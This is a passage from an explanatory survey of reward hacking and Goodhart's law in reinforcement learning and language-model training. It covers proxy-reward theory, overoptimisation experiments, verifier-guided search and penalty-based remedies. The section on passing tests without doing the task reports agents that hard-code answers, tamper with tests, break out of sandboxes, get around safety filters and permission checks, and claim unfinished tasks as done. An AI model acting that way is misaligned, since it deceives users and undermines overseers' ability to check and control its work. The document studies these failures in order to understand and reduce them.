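This argument assumes that a program can choose between two policies at random and then stick to its choice. The policies in Skalse and colleagues' main theorem make a new choice at every step. In a hallway, for example, tossing one coin to decide whether to keep walking left or right is different from tossing a coin before each step. To cover these policies, the proof uses the fact that a policy's average total reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later steps discounted. The possible frequencies fill a solid region. If two such sums both vary across the region but never rank two points in opposite orders, they must rank all its points identically. The same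 is true when only nearly optimal policies are considered, because their frequencies fill a smaller solid region.

Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies that includes at least two with different action frequencies, there is a proxy that differs from the true reward but never conflicts with it. We can find one by starting with the true reward and gradually changing it towards one that reverses some preference. Just before the first reversal, two policies will tie while no other pair has changed places, and the reward at that point is the proxy. Minimax can tolerate a wrong scale for a similar reason, because it compares individual results and never mixtures of them.

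The theorem doesn't show that a conflict will matter. If a program scored a draw as 0.49 instead of 0.5, the two rewards would be hackable, but maximising the wrong reward could lower the expected true score by at most 0.01 of a point. The definition also counts conflicts that training is unlikely to reach. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, although doing so would earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward.

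Some errors in a proxy help training. Policy gradient methods train a program by making outputs more likely if they score above the program's current average. If a mediocre output is already common, training may concentrate on it first, and there is no upper limit on how long it can then take to find the best one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can reach a high true reward much sooner if the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output a low reward.

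### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used the same action frequencies to explain why maximising a proxy often helps at first and later does harm. Each policy is a point in a region with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which it rises fastest. The angle between two directions measures how much the rewards disagree, and an angle of zero means they rank all policies identically.

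The same thing can happen on a walk across a flat field. Suppose the true reward is how far north you are and the proxy is how far north-east, so the angle between them is 45°. If you walk north-east, every metre takes you 0.71 metres north. Then you reach a fence that runs 10° south of due east. Each metre you follow it eastwards raises the proxy by 0.57 metres but lowers the true reward by 0.17 metres.

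In reinforcement learning, the limits on which action frequencies are possible form the boundary of a region. Training that increases the proxy reward as steeply as possible changes direction each time it reaches a new face of this region. After each turn, the proxy rises more slowly and the new direction is more likely to lower the true reward. A smaller angle between the proxy and true rewards makes such a drop less likely.

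To find out how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues trained policies in small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and ones with random rules. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with another random reward in different proportions. As they optimised the proxy more strongly, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. That figure depends on the worlds and rewards they chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail, but it does show that a turning point is common, though not inevitable.

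*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for some methods that choose among a language model's outputs, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction as optimisation gets stronger or reverses exactly once. If it has peaked and begun to fall, optimising harder won't raise it again.

Karwowski and colleagues also worked out when to stop. Suppose we don't know the true reward but are sure that its angle from the proxy is at most θ. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the proxy rises by cos φ for each unit of distance, taking the proxy's own length as 1. The true reward could be as much as φ + θ away from the direction of movement, and it can fall only if that exceeds 90°. This happens when

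cos φ < sin θ

so training should stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ. In the field, sin 45° is 0.71 and following the fence gains only 0.57, so you would stop at the fence.

In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle might fall. At the fence, for example, it stops even someone whose true reward is how far east they are and who would have gained by going on. If the real angle is larger than θ, the rule may give no protection.

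The rule therefore needs a reliable way to measure the distance between two rewards. The angle belongs to a family of measures that *STARC* (2023) introduced. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a measure from this family that runs from 0, when two rewards rank policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. This measure gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from using the wrong reward. The earlier measure by Gleave and colleagues bounds the loss for optimal policies, but *STARC* shows that it doesn't bound the worst-case loss under *STARC*'s broader definition. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart on the newer scale, so a proxy chosen without regard to the goal will usually be nearly at a right angle to it.

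### Why a low average error isn't enough

A proxy can be right almost everywhere and still lead to the worst outcome. In an example from Cross and colleagues, an AI system controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction.

| Setting of the switches | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
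| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The proxy is wrong about one setting in four, and maximising it causes a crash. With 20 switches there would be over a million settings. A proxy that made one such mistake would be right about more than 99.9999% of them, but maximising it would still cause a crash.

Cross and colleagues also proved a version for worlds that vary continuously. For any error rate above zero, however small, some proxy stays within that rate but still has its highest value at the worst possible state. Roughly, they construct it by adding a very narrow spike to the true utility at that state. They acknowledge that this proxy isn't particularly natural, and the theorem doesn't show how likely training is to produce anything like it. The harm also depends on the optimiser being able to find the spike.

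Maximising a learned reward can also make things worse by changing which outputs are common. Suppose a reward model has an average error of 0.001 on its training data. A response that makes up one in 1,000 of the data could have an error of 1, and if a program learned to give that response every time, the average error would rise to 1. The average puts no limit on the error for a response that never appeared in the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that accurate predictions on a language model's original responses don't guarantee good behaviour once training has changed the responses. But if training made no response more than ten times as common as in the data, the average error could rise to at most 0.01.

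The same problem can arise without further training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model produces N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Huang (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that this method can work very well with an imperfect reward model if N is chosen well and the language model produces good responses often enough. Huang also proved that a large N leads to reward hacking.

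*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions the use of average squared error in such results. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which response has the highest score. According to the paper, best-of-N is optimal under a measure that ignores scale, but even with that measure, a large N can still cause reward hacking.

### How much a designer would have to specify

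Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculated how much information about people's preferences a proxy needs if a highly capable AI system is to maximise it safely. They assume that a system acting at random is fairly harmless because it achieves very little, while one that skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal is disastrous. Under their conditions, the number of bits must be at least

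D / p

Here p is a capable system's best chance of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D depends on the gap between an acceptable result and what an arbitrary goal would achieve. If an acceptable result is worth 0.5 and an arbitrary goal would achieve 0.01, D is about 2.3. If p is one in a billion, the minimum is then about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is a lot of information about preferences but not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues expect real tasks to need far more. They suggest that for a system that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

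The proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This assumption is severe because learned rewards work by giving similar outcomes similar values. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with equal values, but they still assume that the value of one group gives no information about the values of the others.

They also proved that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the system doesn't pursue it too hard. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then some proxy, optimised to a limited strength, does better on average than any policy chosen without information. The theorem doesn't show a designer how to find that proxy or that strength.

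## What happens in practice when AI systems maximise an imperfect score?

Experiments can show how far a system can maximise a particular proxy before the true result starts to get worse. The simplest experiments use video games, where anyone can see whether the program is playing well.

### A boat race and a wall of bricks

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, the aim is to finish the race quickly, but players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play by maximising its score. Its designers assumed this would make it race well. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep hitting the same three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored 20% more on average than human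 players.

The points the boat earned for hitting targets are a form of reward shaping, like the bonus that led a simulated bicycle to ride in circles. DeepMind (2020) notes that the points changed the best policy because they weren't based on a potential. With a potential-based bonus, the boat would have gained nothing by returning to where it started.

Programs trained to maximise the score in the Atari game Breakout become excellent players. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The score is still an imperfect measure of good play. Bricks further back are worth more points, so a program may aim for those first when a person would rather clear the screen quickly. But the program can only move the paddle and launch the ball, and each brick disappears when the ball hits it, so the program can't keep scoring from the same bricks.

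CoastRunners and Breakout both have fixed rules and only a few possible actions. These limits aren't enough to make a proxy safe, because CoastRunners still contained a way to score without racing, which its designers didn't notice until a program found it. Breakout has no comparable loophole. Tasks outside games usually allow many more actions, which makes it much harder to rule out loopholes.

### The true score rises, then falls

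Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models often use a reward model, a network that scores responses in place of human judges. People compare pairs of responses, the network learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developers then train the language model to get high scores from the network. Continuing this training past the point where true quality begins to fall is called overoptimisation.

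Measuring overoptimisation directly would be expensive, because people would have to judge responses at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, which compared 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then maximised the smaller models' scores and used the large model to check whether the responses had improved.

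They maximised the score in two ways: best-of-N sampling, which only selects among the language model's responses, and reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. To measure how far each method had moved from the original language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is 0 if two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. For best-of-N, it is approximately

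KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and R is the gain in true score over the original language model, the curves that fitted best were

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The true score peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at log d = α/β − 1 for reinforcement learning. The table shows the best-of-N curve for the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

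| Responses to choose from (N) | KL divergence | d | Gain in true score (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few responses, and the loss after the peak is slow. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

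Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance. The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference. One with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but the true score peaked at almost the same distance for both.

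Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall is that optimisation produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, which is Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors a higher score always means a higher expected true value.

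The large reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, so the experiment does not measure any difference between the model's judgements and what people want.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too. It measured the true score as how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to ones written by people. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

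### Other shapes of curve

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that maximising an imperfect proxy can lead to steady improvement or immediate decline, as well as a rise followed by a fall.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. On medical questions of a kind not used in training, the true score rose to 31.2% after about 240 training steps. By step 600 it had fallen, while the proxy score had climbed to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

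*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy fell early in training while its proxy reward rose. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, its accuracy on separate test questions dropped from 50% to 33%. By the end, out of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

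With some proxies, the true score fell little or not at all over the range tested. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories, using judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as proxies. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes supplied the true score. The six best runs reached their highest true scores between steps 420 and 460, and the main records stopped at about step 460. Larger judges generally gave better results, even when they were much larger than the language model being trained. The best result came with the weakest penalty tested for moving away from the starting model.

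But a high true score in this experiment doesn't necessarily mean good writing. In one setting, 94% of the highest-scoring model's stories began with the same line. This would bother a person who read ten of them, but the 32-billion-parameter judge compared stories in pairs, so it had little chance to detect the repetition.

### How much training data can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' best-of-N experiment with a much larger judge of 70 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and for each reward model found the value of N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true score. This peak grew roughly as the square root of log M. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but M and √M fitted much worse.

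They also proved a limit on the possible gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the chance that any given response is a possible answer to the current prompt. With σ = 1 and p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9, and a million allow at most 5.4. Further gains therefore require many more comparisons, and increasing K beyond the logarithm in the formula doesn't raise the limit.

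The proof assumes that the true scores of different responses are independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models learn from similar responses, which p represents only crudely. In the simplified model, the best possible proxy gives each response its expected true score given the comparisons. Maximising that proxy harder may stop helping, but it never lowers the true score on average. The formula therefore explains why gains level off, but the true score falls only if the reward model gives scores that its data don't support.

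### Search guided by a learned scorer

Language models can also search for an answer much as a chess program searches for a move. The model writes several possible next steps of a solution, a verifier scores each partial solution, and the search continues from the best ones. The verifier serves as the evaluation function. One common kind of verifier predicts the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and another judges whether each step is correct.

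Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared verifier-guided search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes several complete solutions independently. Their search kept a fixed number of partial solutions at each stage and generated eight continuations of each. They counted a problem as solved if any of the finished solutions was correct. The table shows how many percentage points the search was ahead or behind on competition problems from level 1 (easiest) to level 5, with one finished solution and with 32.

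| Problems | Verifier predicts success, 1 solution | Verifier predicts success, 32 solutions | Verifier checks steps, 1 solution | Verifier checks steps, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
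| Level 5, after training only on easier levels | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search did better than repeated sampling at every difficulty level with one solution but worse with 32, and it fell furthest behind on the harder problems, where search ought to be most useful. Both methods solved more problems as the number of solutions grew, but repeated sampling improved faster.

In 77% to 89% of its failures, depending on the problems and the language model, the search guided by predicted success had found workable partial solutions but at some stage discarded all of them because the verifier scored them too low. Alpha-beta pruning never changes the answer, but this search can, because it permanently discards anything with a low estimate. Repeated sampling avoids the problem because no verifier can discard a solution before it is finished.

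When Yu and colleagues increased the number of first-step candidates for the verifier to choose from, to as many as 256, more problems had at least one workable candidate, but the verifier was only slightly better at selecting one, and sometimes worse.

The comparison does favour repeated sampling in one respect. One correct solution among 32 is useful only if there is a reliable way to find it, such as a proof checker or a set of tests. Otherwise, something like a verifier still has to choose the final answer.

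*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) found steady gains from having a language model, acting as a verifier, choose between actions that an agent proposed at each step. As the number of proposals increased from one to nine, the success rate rose from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a set of customer-service tasks, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. When the verifier chose between complete answers to problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 90%. These figures count only the system's final answer, so they don't depend on someone else finding the right one. But nine proposals is a small number, and Yu and colleagues' searches also did well when they kept only a few solutions.

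Other 2026 experiments found problems at larger N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that ordinary best-of-N still improves at first and then gets worse as N grows. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that control robots, choosing among up to 75 candidates. As N grew, the selected candidates were increasingly ones whose scores were too high, as the optimizer's curse predicts. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, identifies the difficulty of building reliable scorers and the amount of computation required as the two main obstacles to this kind of search.

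### Is the most accurate reward model the best one?

Developers often compare reward models by accuracy, the percentage of response pairs that a model puts in the right order. If there are no ties, accuracy is Kendall's tau on a different scale. Best-of-N, like minimax, only compares scores, so a reward model that orders every pair correctly works as well for it as the true reward.

Reinforcement learning also uses the differences between scores. Suppose a language model gives a good answer half the time and a bad answer the other half. If the reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50, it ranks them correctly, but a basic training step changes the probabilities only about a hundredth as much as it would if the scores were 1 and 0. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix this example. That fix wouldn't be practical if the reward model also gave some very rare responses scores near 0 or 1,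 because the gaps between those scores and the others would become enormous.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training is slow whenever a reward model's scores vary little across the responses the language model is likely to give. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

1 / (variance of the scores)^(1/3)

so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. They also proved that a reward model with a perfect ranking can be arbitrarily slower to train with than one that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate model in that proof is a special case, because it gives one good response a much higher score than everything else.

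Their experiments used a less extreme comparison. They treated a strong reward model as the true reward and trained five others on different mixtures of the language model's own responses and responses from elsewhere. They also made a version of the true reward that kept the ranking but reduced the differences between scores. The table shows three of the five mixtures alongside the true reward and its compressed version, all adjusted to a common scale.

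| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the language model's own responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the language model's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with smaller differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

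Training on the compressed version raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one proxy even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, though, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

Across these reward models, the variance of the scores correlated at 0.83 with the improvement after one pass, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively, partly because Razin and colleagues had included a perfectly accurate model that they had deliberately made ineffective for training. They also found that the best reward model differed from one language model to another, because a reward model's scores may vary a lot across one language model's responses but little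 across another's.

Other studies also found that accuracy alone doesn't predict the result of training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its new test of reward-model accuracy predicted best-of-N performance well, but that a high score was necessary, not sufficient, for good results in reinforcement learning. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model once with each of two judges that had similar accuracy on standard tests. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but the language model improved with one judge and became much worse with the other.

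Raychev and colleagues compared judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size. But in seven of eight comparisons, language models trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak. Even among versions of the same reasoning judge, training with one that was 79.2% accurate gave better results than training with a later one that was 82.3% accurate.

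This result may depend on which model did the judging. The large judge that supplied the true score answered immediately, so it might have shared the preferences of the smaller judges that also answered immediately. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different language model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the immediate judges in 42 pairs, close to the 40 expected by chance.

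### Passing the test without doing the task

Programming agents now provide many examples like the boat race. Developers often reward an agent when its code passes automatic tests, but a program can pass them without working properly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents write the expected answers directly into their code or tamper with the tests. They sometimes do this while noting in their written reasoning that their instructions forbid it.

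*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every leading model it tested exploited flaws in how designers had specified a task. Grok 4 did so most often and Claude models least often. Training models to reason with reinforcement learning substantially increased the rate, so more training on imperfect rewards can make this behaviour more common.

Laboratories measure the problem by giving models tasks that have no honest solution, so a model that seems to succeed must have cheated. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives the following rates of cheating for that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The last two columns show the rates when the prompt told the model not to cheat.

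| Impossible tasks | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6, told not to cheat | Mythos Preview, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | 24.0% | 13.3% | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The digest also lists cases in which Mythos Preview quietly reinterpreted a problem or made up input data.

Later models did better on a similar test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Most tasks could only be solved by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models did that it suspected it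 was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Rates measured on impossible tasks are a poor guide to ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and reported the results in the model's *System Card* (2026). In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or started other agents with those checks turned off. Anthropic concluded that the model did so to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. The *System Card* also reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to say it had completed a task when it hadn't.

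## What can be done with an evaluation known to be partly wrong?

An imperfect score tends to do the most harm when a system moves far from the behaviour on which people tested the score. Most remedies therefore limit how far the system can move from that behaviour, or how much it relies on scores for unfamiliar behaviour.

### Staying close to the original model

Developers who train a language model with a reward model usually add a penalty for KL divergence, the measure that Gao and colleagues used for distance from the original model. Training then maximises

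average score − β × KL divergence

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. The best policy under this formula multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a language model gives a mediocre answer, scored 0, about 90% of the time and a good answer, scored 1, about 10% of the time. One answer in a million is gibberish that the reward model mistakenly scores 10. The table shows how the best policy changes as the penalty gets weaker.

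| β | Good answer | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 22.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.75 | 20.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% |

A strong penalty keeps the gibberish rare but also prevents most of the possible improvement. A developer who sees only the reward model's scores can't tell which penalty strength is best.

### When a KL penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous average score while staying as close as we like to the original model. The policy does this by making all responses that score above a high threshold far more common than they were in the original model, though still a small share of the total.

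Suppose a score exceeds x with probability 1/x³, as in the earlier power-law example, and we raise the total probability of scores above t to 10/t. Those scores average 1.5t, so they add about 15 to the overall average whatever t is. But the KL divergence shrinks as t grows:

| Threshold t | Responses above it, new policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
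| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

In the last row, 99.999% of responses come from the same range as before, so true quality is practically unchanged. If scores were normally distributed, a KL divergence of 0.0003 could raise the average by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

Training may not find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

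Two open reward models were tested to find out which case applies in practice. The scores they gave to thousands of texts were roughly normal in most tests, though one result was ambiguous. A search was also run for texts that one of the models would score very highly. Using the best of these for 1% of responses would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 but raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, so it can't rule out worse ones.

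Kwa and colleagues suspect that true quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the reward models' errors depended on true quality. In their example, true values have a standard deviation of 1, and errors have a standard deviation of 2 but occur only for answers worth between −1 and 1. Nearly all the highest scores then go to answers worth at most 1, although better answers exist.

Capping the scores would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, because a rare response could no longer add much to the average. But a cap can also be a mistake. For example, capped rewards would penalize a stock-trading program no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

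### Penalising changes in what happens

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a definition of a reasonable proxy and derives a different penalty from it. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that a trusted reference policy usually reaches, but elsewhere the two rewards can differ by any amount. The paper defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

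In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy is average speed. In normal traffic, journeys are shorter when average speed is higher. But cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while drivers on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

To derive the penalty, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation. Then

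proxy = r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × remainder

where the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward under the reference policy. A new policy visits some situations more often and others less often. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures this change. For each action in each situation, it takes the new frequency divided by the old one, subtracts 1, squares the result, and averages these squares under the reference policy. The change can raise the average remainder by at most √χ², so

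gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1.25, the true reward rises by at least 0.41. If χ² is 4 instead, the true reward could fall by up to 0.25. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the policy to maximise the proxy minus a multiple of √χ².

This penalty covers the situations a policy reaches, while the usual KL penalty covers only its choice of action in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time took actions close to the reference policy's, but patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range.

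The χ² divergence also grows faster when something rare becomes common. If a response becomes 1,000 times as likely, KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, 6.9, while χ² uses the ratio itself. In the gibberish example, a suitable χ² penalty would make each answer's probability grow in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. The good answer would then get 99.99% of the probability and the gibberish 0.01%. With a much weaker χ² penalty, the gibberish would still get most of the probability.

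Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. For the language model, the situation is just the prompt, so penalising actions and penalising frequencies are equivalent.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL on actions | Proxy, χ² on frequencies | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
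| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Maximising the proxy without a penalty was always worse than keeping the reference policy. The χ² penalty did best of the three ways of using the proxy, but in the pandemic simulation it still did far worse than training on the true reward. A penalty for leaving a mediocre reference policy also makes it harder to find a much better policy.

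These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that a developer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the strength this way. They instead train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward whose correlation with the proxy is r. Its guaranteed gain is

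r × gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy)²)

which is 0.5 in the earlier example instead of 0.41. In experiments, their policies had better worst-case results than the earlier method and earned competitive true rewards.

Liu and colleagues also found that policies trained with the earlier method still entered situations the reference policy never reached, where the correlation provides no guarantee. They traced this to undertraining the network that estimates how the frequencies have changed. But their own method still needs a value for r, and they have no principled way to choose one, so they tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case result.

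### Choosing from the top instead of the very top

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, which chooses at random among highly rated actions instead of always taking the highest-rated one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that it starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by estimated utility, and picks one at random from the top 10%, or some other fraction.

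Picking from the top 10% makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as great. If a person would take some disastrous action one time in a million, the quantiliser would take it at most one time in 100,000, however highly the evaluation rated it. A maximiser would take it every time if it had the highest rating.

Best-of-N sampling similarly makes any particular response at most N times as likely, because each of the N samples has the original chance of being that response. Best-of-100 and a quantiliser that picks from the top 1% therefore both make a response at most 100 times as likely. But the quantiliser's choice beats 99.5% of responses on average, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same limit on expected harm does better than a quantiliser.

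The limit is weaker when an agent makes many choices. If a disaster requires 20 particular actions in a row, and each becomes ten times as likely, the whole sequence can become 10²⁰ times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Quantilisers also depend heavily on the trusted distribution. If harmful actions make up a tenth of it and have the highest estimated utility, a quantiliser choosing from the top tenth will always choose a harmful action.

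### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

Huang developed a replacement for best-of-N that applies a χ² penalty when choosing among a language model's responses and needs no further training. It accepts or rejects sampled responses at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. Huang proved that its performance does not get worse as the number of samples grows. In Huang's tests on primary-school maths problems, accuracy eventually fell with best-of-N but not with the new method.

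No way of choosing can fully make up for an inaccurate reward model. Huang proved that for any method there are cases where it falls short of a good policy by at least

¼ × √(C × mean squared error)

where C measures how rarely the original model gives that policy's responses. If the good policy always gives an answer that the original model gives 1% of the time, C is 100. With a mean squared error of 0.01, the shortfall is then at least 0.25.

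*From Curiosity to Caution* criticises Huang's method as too conservative because it limits all unusual responses, including good ones. The paper's own method subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score for each response, based on how unfamiliar the response looks. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. When it predicts poorly, the response is probably unlike those it learned from. The penalty is a multiple of the prediction error, and the method picks the response with the highest remaining score.

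The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first at the best N for each method and then with 512 responses. The small network learned only from answers to the primary-school problems.

| Problems | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school maths | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| Competition maths | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
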